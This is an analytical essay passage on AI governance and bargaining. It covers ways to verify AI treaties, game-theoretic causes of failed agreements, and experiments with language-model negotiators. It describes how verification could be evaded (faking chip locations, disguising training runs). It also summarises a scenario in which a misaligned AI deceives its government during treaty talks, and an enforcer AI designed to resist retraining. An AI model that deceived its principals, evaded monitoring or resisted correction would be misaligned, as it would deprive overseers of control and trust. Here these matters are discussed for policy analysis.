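Ammann's proposal assumes that AI advances fairly gradually and that nobody gains a decisive advantage. It also assumes that defence will leave the coalition's members with some resources for themselves. She guesses that it will, but admits that this is an empirical question. Her coalitions therefore depend on the same uncertain military balance as Drexler's plan. She is more specific than Drexler about what people would need to build, and the hardest part is probably a way to check a rival's promises.

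### Revealing some facts and hiding the rest

A state that limits its AI projects will want proof that its rivals do too, but no state wants to hand over its models or military plans. Structured transparency means revealing only agreed facts, and only to agreed parties. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools for this, such as automatic redaction, limits on the questions inspectors may ask, fixed periods of access, and permissions that several parties must grant together. AI could also search confidential records for suspicious patterns and report only the kinds of finding that both sides had agreed to share.

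*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would do something like this for a data centre. It sits on the cables to the outside world and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that passes through. The other side gets only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the other side picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator can't substitute different data, because its hash wouldn't match. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

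The operator might try to smuggle information out in the timing or technical labels of messages, so the device also rewrites these. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the other side receives, so neither side has to trust a chip that the other made.

The device is meant to stop the results of a secret computation from leaving the data centre, but it can't monitor what happens inside. Somebody still has to make sure that there are no other cables and that nobody carries the results out by hand. So far the device exists only as a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

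### Checking limits on AI development

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computations happened as described, that the resulting models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres ran no undeclared computations, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms that might help, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes several of the same methods. The table compares the main ones.

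| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | Undeclared sites, activity between visits | Usable now |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, the difference between AI and other heavy computing | Usable now for large sites |
| Timed signals to chips | Chips outside their permitted region | Chips whose secret keys an attacker has copied | Near-term |
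| Power and network measurements | Patterns typical of AI training | Training that the operator disguises as other work | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Activity logs and repeat computations | False reports of what chips computed | Chips outside the scheme | Needs research |
| Confidential computation | Whether a secret model passed an agreed test | Attacks on the hardware, large jobs across many chips | Needs research for use in treaties |
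| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Total computing, use without a licence | Older chips, physical tampering | Needs research |

Timed signals can show how far away a chip could be because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think the United States could set up methods for checking the location, users and uses of exported chips in about a year. They think these methods could also help monitor international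 agreements.

Power measurements are harder to interpret. In cooperative settings, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic test against operators trying to hide it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) starts to address this gap, though only in the laboratory. It uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden inside a declared service for users.

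Confidential computation runs programs in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. The processor produces a signed statement of what it ran, so a state could show that its model had passed a safety test without revealing the model. The state might cheat by submitting a weaker model, so MIRI suggests checking that the tested model is identical to the one in use. According to Ansari, the protection on current AI chips doesn't extend to jobs that run on many chips at once, and training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips. Meters inside chips are further off. One estimate is 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years for them to spread widely enough.

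The hardest problem is finding hidden chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of their measures concern chips that inspectors already know about. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its search for the buildings that house them covered only large sites and located 15 per cent of the total. A state could fill a 10,000-chip data centre by hiding about one in 2,000 of the world's leading AI chips.

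New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. If states monitored production, they would mainly have to find chips that companies sold before the agreement began. But a small hidden stock becomes more dangerous as developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power. Developers are also learning to spread training across distant sites, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents.

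No single verification method has to be perfect if several are used together. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: features built into chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think that the last three could offer some assurance fairly soon, but that states could probably get around the three technical layers unless much more research is done. If each layer independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the three human layers together would have a 66 per cent chance, and all six would have an 88 per cent chance. In the earlier model, when dominance was worth 300, rivals needed at least a 68 per cent chance of timely detection to deter cheating.

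These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a police state that frightens its engineers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Evidence that takes months to analyse may also arrive too late.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It proposes special hardware in each data centre and a shared, mutually verified data centre for private checks. Its outlook is much less hopeful for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where detailed inspection would face severe political obstacles. On this evidence, a treaty on very large training runs looks feasible after several years of preparation, but a treaty on small, concealed projects does not.

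### An AI that enforces the treaty

Parties need a way to stop violations as well as detect them. Chips with off-switches could provide one, since they would stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their licences, but few states would let a rival control the switch. Ansari discusses schemes in which several governments must jointly approve a large training run. Nobody has built a prototype, and the designers would have to decide what happens when one government doesn't reply.

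One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a more radical solution in which American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty and jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1. It is designed to put enforcing the treaty first, regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two countries install it on special chips at the same pace, so neither can safely back out halfway.

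Each government would have to believe that Consensus-1 has no hidden goals, that the chips run nothing else, and that its rival hasn't kept a second AI system in reserve. It would also have to trust the AI that negotiated for it, because human experts might not be able to check the new system's design. In the scenario, China's trust is misplaced. Its AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and it uses the negotiations to advance those goals.

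Mistakes in the treaty would be more serious with an enforcer, even a faithful one. If one government could change Consensus-1 alone, the treaty would offer little protection. If nobody could change it, every error would be permanent. The governments could require joint consent to any change, but then whichever side benefited from an error could refuse to correct it.

Present methods are far from good enough for this. MIRI notes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, and that models still violate the written specifications their developers train them to follow. Consensus-1 would solve the commitment problem only for governments that could already verify an AI's goals, and verifying those goals may be harder than solving the commitment problem.

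### Agreeing because forecasts differ

A jointly owned AI also needs a way to choose between its owners when their interests conflict. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that the obvious method, giving each owner's interests a fixed weight, can waste possible gains when the owners disagree about what will happen.

In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot will see the cake as either red or green. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will see red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see green, and each knows what the other believes.

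If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot that uses fixed weights can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it divides the cake whatever colour it sees. Outside that range, it gives everything to the same person every time.

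Critch showed that an AI whose policy is on the Pareto frontier must at each step choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the owners' starting weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities each owner gave to what the AI has since observed, and E₁ and E₂ are how well each owner would expect to do if the AI took the action. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes nine to one, and Alice gets the cake.

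The weights shift as the AI observes more. Suppose Alice gave each of five independent events a 60 per cent chance, Bob gave each a 40 per cent chance, and all five happened. Alice's share of the total weight would rise from 50 to 88 per cent.

The same idea could help the overconfident governments A and B from the first section, which couldn't agree on any fixed division of 30 because each expected 16.2 from a contest. Suppose they instead agree to work together and test their AI systems in two years, with 25 going to the side that does better and 5 to the other. If each is 90 per cent sure of doing better, their overconfidence helps them agree, because each expects 23 from the deal and prefers it to a contest.

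As with the earlier coin toss, the loser will regret the deal and may try to break it. Under Critch's formula the loser can fare even worse, because an owner who assigned zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight. Such an agreement therefore needs especially strong enforcement.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. An AI that serves only Alice can be on the Pareto frontier, but Bob would never agree to build it. And Critch assumes that each owner knows the other's true beliefs. In practice, Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without Bob to get a larger starting weight, or misreport her beliefs about what the AI will do for her. Critch left the problem of making the owners honest to later work.

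## Why parties who could all gain may fail to agree

Parties can have AI delegates, inspectors and enforceable contracts and still fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. War is the most studied example. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree in advance on the division they expect a war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such an agreement. His answers apply to most disputes in which either side can stop negotiating and do damage.

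### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a territory or the income from a new industry. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A a and B b, so A can expect p − a from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − b.

A prefers a share x to war if x is more than p − a. B gets the remaining 1 − x and prefers that to war if x is less than p + b. So any share for A between p − a and p + b is better than war for both sides. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from war.

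If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. Such a range exists however unequal the two sides are. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.95, B will have to accept a very small share, but still does better than it would by fighting.

Overconfidence can rule out every deal, as it did for the two governments in the first section. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, so it wants at least 0.7. B thinks A's chance is 0.5, so B expects 0.4 from war and will let A have no more than 0.6. No deal satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than their combined costs, a + b. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2.

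### A costlier war leaves more to haggle over

If war made each side lose 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would settle for 0.6 and B would offer up to 0.7, so a deal would be possible again despite their disagreement. Drexler's abundance can help in this way. If a war would forfeit a large part of AI's benefits, both sides have more to lose from fighting, so they can reach a deal even when they are more wrong about each other.

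But a wider range doesn't determine where in it they will settle. If they agree that p is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.3, A's share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. With the logarithmic utility that Drexler assumes, the difference in utility between A's best and worst acceptable shares has risen from 0.34 to 1.10, whatever the size of the total. Each side has more reason to avoid war, but it also has about three times as much to gain from hard bargaining. A side that seems willing to risk war can exploit the other's caution.

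### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon argues that two leaders who reason well and have the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a war, so any lasting disagreement must come from secrets or from the difficulty of predicting something so complicated. Secrets alone don't explain why the sides fight, since they could share what they know and settle. But each side also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

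Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its plan of attack to prove them, it might have ruined the plan. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. But Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

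Secrets can lead to war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.1, but only B knows its own costs. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is reluctant, with costs of 0.3, and a 40 per cent chance that it is resolute, with costs of 0.1. Either kind of B would give in to a demand for just under 0.7. If A demands just under 0.9, a reluctant B will give in and a resolute one will fight. The larger demand gives A an expected payoff of about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. This is more than the smaller demand would bring, so A does better to accept a 40 per cent risk of war.

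Asking B whether it is willing to fight won't help, because a reluctant B would also say yes. To prove its resolve, B has to do something a reluctant B wouldn't dare do, such as mobilising its army. That may start the war it was meant to prevent. Fearon adds that a state may even fight a war it expects to lose, to show other rivals that it is hard to subdue.

AI could reduce disagreements that come from poor forecasting. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that investors with superintelligent advisers might disagree less often about what to expect. The same may be true of generals. But AI also creates new secrets. A state that has found a flaw in its rival's networks can't prove this without giving the rival a chance to fix it, and new weapons have no battle record for outsiders to judge them by. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues,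 2025) lists deception and bargaining under private information among the dangers of AI systems that deal with one another. AI will probably make agreement easier in ordinary commerce, where much of the disagreement is about forecasts, and harder in a fast arms race, where the secrets are mostly new capabilities.

### A limit on every bargaining procedure

A better way of negotiating can't fully solve the problem that each party may hide what a deal is worth to them. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a seller with one object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within its range, and the ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Either person can refuse to take part, and no outsider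 subsidises the deal. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

In one example, a seller has an object that a buyer may want, and each person's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, the gains would average 1/6. The best they can do is to name prices at the same time and, if the buyer's price is higher, trade at the average of the two. The seller then has a reason to ask for more than the object is worth to them, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. A seller who values the object at 0.5 will ask for 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 will offer 0.55, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

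The buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. Their combined gains average 9/64, about 84 per cent of the 1/6 they would average if every worthwhile trade happened. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the ones with the least to gain. To make them all happen, an outsider would have to pay the pair a subsidy averaging at least 1/6, which is as much as the pair would gain on average from trading.

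Other cases can be worse. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no procedure can guarantee more. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a result that no share is guaranteed if the two parties' values are correlated. Rivals in AI may well be in this position, because what an agreement is worth to each of them depends on how the same technology turns out.

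The theorem covers every possible procedure, so faster or cleverer delegates can't get around it, but it doesn't apply when the gains from trade are certain to be large enough. If the seller's value is certain to be between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 2 and 3, they can trade at 1.5 every time, whatever their exact values. Abundance therefore helps if both sides can be sure that any reasonable agreement is better than none. They still have to agree on a price, and the seller would prefer 1.9 to 1.5.

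*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists other ways to reduce the loss. Trade becomes nearly efficient when there are many buyers and sellers, and it can be fully efficient between two parties if the expected gains are large and an outsider is willing to balance the budget. A car-sharing market might have enough buyers and sellers, but two superpowers can't easily find another superpower to bargain with or an outsider rich enough to cover the difference.

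### Revealing a secret on conditions

A party can also try to prove its private information to the other. Suppose B, in the earlier example, is resolute and has evidence of its low costs. If B shows A the evidence, A will lower its demand from 0.9 to 0.7. B then gets 0.3, which is only what it expected from war, so it gains nothing by revealing its military secrets.

B would do better with conditional disclosure, in which it shows the evidence only if A first binds itself to demand no more than 0.6 if the evidence is sound. B then gets 0.4 instead of 0.3, and A gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it could expect from fighting a resolute B. A reluctant B has no such evidence, so A can still demand 0.9 from it. Before learning which kind of B it faces, A expects 0.78 this way, compared with 0.74 from demanding 0.9 of either kind.

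This works only if B can't fake the evidence, A can't break its promise, and A can't use what it learns to plan an attack. Structured transparency could help with the last condition, for example through an AI inspector that reported only "resolute" or "not resolute". The inspector might examine factories and missiles, but it would struggle to measure a cabinet's willingness to accept casualties.

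### Promises that a rising power won't keep

Two sides may fight even when neither has secrets. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight in the 1930s as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Secrecy also doesn't easily explain long civil wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

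Powell builds on Fearon's account of the commitment problem. Suppose A and B share an income of 1 every year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year on. If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48 a year. If it waits, A will be able to insist on 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a year, which leaves B with 0.44.

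Both would prefer a permanent equal split to a war now, because A can currently expect only 0.32 from fighting. But A would have no reason to honour that split once it was stronger, and B knows this. Even if A gave up its entire share this year, B would still fight if B values each year at least 93 per cent as much as the year before. Fearon stresses that B fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

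Powell's general condition is that fighting breaks out when power shifts by more, within one period, than the surplus the sides gain from peace. In this model, if war destroys a share d of the income and A's chance of winning will rise by r, sufficiently patient states fight when

r × (1 − d) > d.

In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If A's chance instead rose by 0.03 a year for ten years, the product would be only 0.024 each year, and A could compensate B along the way. The speed of the change matters as much as its size, so AI would worsen this problem if it gave one side a sudden lead.

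Abundance offers some protection against war. Since r can't be more than 1, the condition for war can't hold if war destroys at least half of the income. So if a war would forfeit most of AI's benefits, a state that cared only about income would do better to accept even certain subordination than to fight. But if a quick strike would leave the data centres and factories intact, d is small and a modest shift in power is enough to cause a war.

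First-strike advantages create a similar problem and give rise to one version of the security dilemma. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.5 if B did. If war costs each side 0.1, A would attack unless its share were at least 0.65, and B would attack if A's share were more than 0.6. Both would still prefer many divisions to war, but none would hold, because at least one side would always gain by attacking first. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages usually narrow the range of divisions that would hold, rather than eliminate it. The leaders of 1914 thought such advantages were huge, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer.

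Some concessions make agreement harder because they strengthen the side that receives them. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips may be similar, since a state that hands them over to keep the peace may later face a stronger rival with bigger demands.

Powell also describes a separate cause of war, the cost of staying armed. Suppose two equally strong states split a total income of 1, and each spends 0.1 on deterring the other, leaving it with 0.4. If a war would destroy a tenth of the total income and let the winner take the rest and disarm, each state expects 0.45 from fighting, which is more than it gets from peace. Drexler's massive defences could create this problem if they were expensive, or remove it if AI made them cheap enough.

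A rising state can reassure its rival by giving away some of its new strength. In classical diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes compensated others for this reason, and a leader in AI could share its models or slow down. An AI enforcer like Consensus-1 could also hold a rising state to its promises, but both sides would have to trust the enforcer before the shift in power began.

### Prizes that cannot be shared

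Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes can't be divided. Two princes can't both be king of Spain, and two religions may each insist on sole possession of a temple. If A must have everything or nothing, it's possible that no division falls inside the bargaining range.

Fearon is least convinced by the explanation that parties fail to agree because the thing in dispute cannot be divided. States can still compromise by paying each other, linking one dispute to another, or taking turns. In 1898, for example, President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

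Powell argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem. Suppose A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.6 and war would lower each side's payoff by 0.1. The two sides could instead draw lots for the temple, with a 60 per cent chance for A. This would raise A's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 and B's from 0.3 to 0.4. Since a lottery is always possible, the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

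AI should help more with indivisible prizes than with the other two causes. It can search thousands of side issues for something to offer in exchange, and run a lottery that neither side can rig. But control of the first superintelligence could become a new indivisible prize if whoever held it could ignore any earlier bargain. Better software also won't persuade worshippers who consider it a sin to draw lots for a temple.

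### Racing to commit first

Commitments make bargains possible, but a side can also use them to get a larger share. In the earlier case, p is 0.6, war costs each side 0.1, and both know this. If A can bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.69, B does best to accept the remaining 0.31, because it expects only 0.3 from war. But B could have committed first, binding itself to fight unless it got 0.49. Each side therefore wants to commit first, a situation called a commitment race. If both commit at the same time, their demands add up to 1.18 out of a total of 1, and they must fight a war that neither wanted.

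Knowing more than a rival can be a disadvantage when two parties, A and B, are racing to commit first. If B looks at A's commitment before making its own, B will have to give way, so it may prefer to commit without looking. B then risks binding itself before it understands what the dispute is about or how strong A is.

Governments can usually find an excuse to back down, but an AI system can act within milliseconds, and its makers could design it so that nobody can change its instructions in time. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments as risks, and their possible remedies include keeping humans involved and limiting the power to commit. But a state that can't bind itself also can't reassure a declining rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about the "iron-clad contracts" that superintelligence could enable, but the same technology could also make ultimatums impossible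 to withdraw.

### Programs that read each other

One proposed remedy is to make commitments depend on each other. In a program game, each party hands its decision to a program that can read the other party's program before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, A could submit a program that cooperates if B's program is identical and defects otherwise. If B submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 2. Neither side gains by changing its program, and it doesn't matter who submits first.

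The remedy assumes that each side can understand the other's program and be sure that this program is the one that will run. That is hard to check for large AI models, because nobody can simply read their behaviour from their billions of parameters. Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since two programs that behave the same way would fail to cooperate if their code differed by a single character. More flexible programs could simulate each other or look for a proof of how the other will behave.

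Reading each other's programs prevents betrayal, but it doesn't determine which agreement the parties write into them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) notes that many theorems, known as folk theorems, show that with the right commitments, any feasible outcome can be stable if it gives each party at least what it could guarantee for itself. A program that requires 0.69 for A can therefore be as stable as one that requires 0.51. If A submits the first and B submits the second, they still end up fighting.

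### Two ideas of a fair share

A party may refuse a profitable offer because it considers the division unfair. This can be sensible, since a party that accepts any offer better than nothing will receive very poor offers. But if both sides refuse unfair offers and have different ideas of fairness, they may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

Suppose A has an income of 16 and B has 4, and a joint project would add 10. A thinks incomes should grow in proportion, which gives 24 to A and 6 to B. B thinks they should share the gain equally, which gives 21 to A and 9 to B. Both would gain from any division that gives A between 16 and 26. But if A insists on 24 and B insists on 9, their demands total 33 when there is only 30, and the project fails. If B has four times as many people as A, it might want equal income per person, which would leave A with 6, far less than the 16 it has today.

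B can protect itself from unfair demands without always refusing them. If A demands a gain of 8 instead of the 5 that B considers fair, B can accept with a probability of 60 per cent. A then expects to gain 4.8, slightly less than the 5 it would get from an equal split, so it doesn't profit from demanding more. If A makes the demand anyway because it sincerely believes proportional growth is fair, the project still has a 60 per cent chance of going ahead. This works only if B commits to the policy in advance and both sides agree on how large the gains are.

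AI could quickly work out what each standard implies, and might find one that both sides accept. But it can't settle the choice by calculation, because choosing a standard usually means choosing a division of the gains. AI delegates that each side has trained to defend its own standard could also make both sides more stubborn.

### Why a few threats could do so much harm

Parties can also commit themselves to threats. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

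Someone who is known never to give in isn't worth threatening. But Alice might threaten Bob because she thinks he is bluffing when he says he won't give in, or she might have committed herself to the threat before learning that he meant it. She would then have to carry it out, and nobody would gain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that even a few executed threats could outweigh the large gains from trade. This could happen if bad things count for more than good ones, or if creating something terrible takes fewer resources than creating something equally good. Suppose people use 99 units of resources on good things and 1 unit on executed threats. If each unit used on good things produces 1 unit of value, and the unit used on threats does 100 units of harm, the harm comes to 100 and the good to 99. The world would then be slightly worse than if neither the good things nor the threats had existed.

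Threats can also do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to people who do make them. The two authors aren't sure that a legal system to prevent this would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They say that they haven't studied threats in depth, and that little has been published on the subject because spreading such ideas could make threats more likely.

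Greater wealth gives victims more to lose and extortionists more means to do harm. An AI delegate with precise information about its owner's priorities is useful in negotiations, but if that information leaks, an extortionist can learn exactly what to threaten.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a partial remedy in 2022, called a safe Pareto improvement. Parties who don't agree on who should win a dispute can still agree to change its possible outcomes so that, however it would have ended, no one does worse and at least one party may do better.

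Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on the game of chicken. A and B each choose to dare or swerve, and if both dare, they crash. B can also concede. Whatever A does, conceding gives A 8 and B 0. B would never concede on its own, because it always does better by swerving. The table shows the remaining outcomes, with A's payoff first.

| A's choice | B's choice | Original game | New game |
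|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If each side expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5 and will reject a coin toss between their two favourite outcomes, which is worth only 3 on average. Both can still accept the new game, because it is at least as good for each side as the original, whatever that side believes about the other.

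In the new game, A and B first bind themselves to act on the result, then secretly write down "dare" or "swerve" and reveal their choices together. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes. A gets 8 and pays B 3, so A ends with 5 and B with 3. If both write "swerve", B still concedes, but A pays B 4. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each expects −2 instead of −9.

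In this game, softening the crash doesn't change either side's reasons to dare or swerve, because it turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, which halves all the differences between outcomes. In both versions, A should dare only if it thinks there is less than a 1 in 6 chance that B will. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the two sides will make the same choices in both.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build such improvements into programs that read each other's code. In their method, called "renegotiation", the programs work out what they would have done by default, then replace it with an outcome at least as good for both. In Alice and Bob's case, the programs could replace an executed threat against real animals with something less terrible, while preserving both sides' reasons to threaten or resist.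 If the substitute frightened Bob less without also being less bad for Alice to carry out, she might prefer her original threat.

The method assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs well enough to construct the new game and can bind themselves to its results. In the example, they must also be able to pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that when parties can't pay each other, being able to destroy value sometimes helps, because it can keep incentives unchanged when an improvement would otherwise benefit the wrong party. If the parties can sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the result, safe improvements exist in almost every game where their interests aren't exactly opposed. In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between parties, made improvements much more common and larger.

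A safe improvement doesn't end the dispute. If both sides dare, they still crash in 5 cases out of 12. They may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In this game, another improvement would give A 2 more than the original game in every outcome and B nothing extra, while a third would do the reverse. The two sides could therefore repeat their quarrel over fairness, and if they failed to settle it, they would be left with the original game and its full-sized crash.

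## Experiments with AI systems as negotiators, mediators and players

The bargainers in these models know exactly what they want and never miscalculate. Researchers have begun to test how actual AI systems bargain, mostly using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. These systems usually reach agreement, but it is harder to tell whether the agreements are good, because a deal can leave everyone better off than no deal and still fall short of the Pareto frontier.

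### Agents that trade for people

The test closest to Krier's AI delegates is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would buy or sell and at what price. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained in ordinary language without consulting the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. They rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

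Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though only one led to real exchanges. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The employees didn't notice the difference. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

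Selling the bike for $65 instead of $38 moves $27 from the buyer to the seller without creating any value. Either price could be on the frontier, so the stronger model's advantage there was only in dividing the gains. But people represented by Opus made about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku, which suggests that Haiku may have missed some worthwhile trades. Opus also made mistakes, such as buying one man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic didn't work out which trades would have been best, so nobody knows how close the market came to the frontier. The participants were volunteers from the company that built the agents, trading cheap goods with colleagues they had little reason to cheat.

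### When one side has a stronger model

The stronger model also gained more in other tests. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini over simulated supply contracts in which the parties had private information. Every negotiation between the two models ended in a deal, and the deals captured about 97 per cent of the possible joint gains. Deals between two copies of the same model captured about as much, so GPT-5.2's larger share came at the weaker model's expense. GPT-5.2 gained more by holding out for longer, whether it was buying or selling. The 97 per cent figure leaves out losses from the delay, which might be small for a supply contract but large in an arms race. Between models from different companies, general ability did not reliably predict which side would gain more.

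*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger and stronger models got better prices in simulated consumer purchases, and that the seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's. The two sides bargained only over price, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. The experiment can therefore measure which side bargains better, but not whether AI helps both sides.

Even capable models can fail to adjust to their bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave AI buyers and sellers good or bad alternatives to a deal, and more or less time. In theory, a seller with a poor alternative should accept less. The models tested came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generation and its contemporaries, and most ignored this. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models often conceded more when they were in a strong position. Final prices clustered at the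 edges of the bargaining range, where one side gets almost all the gain. Both sides could accept these deals, but few people would want to rely on an agent that bargains this way.

An agent may also understand the other side but fail to use what it knows. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), telling agents about their partner's priorities raised the joint gains. But when only the seller had this information, the buyer got the benefit, because the seller made concessions without asking for anything in return. This helps increase the joint gains, but it would give the seller's owner a reason to look for a tougher agent.

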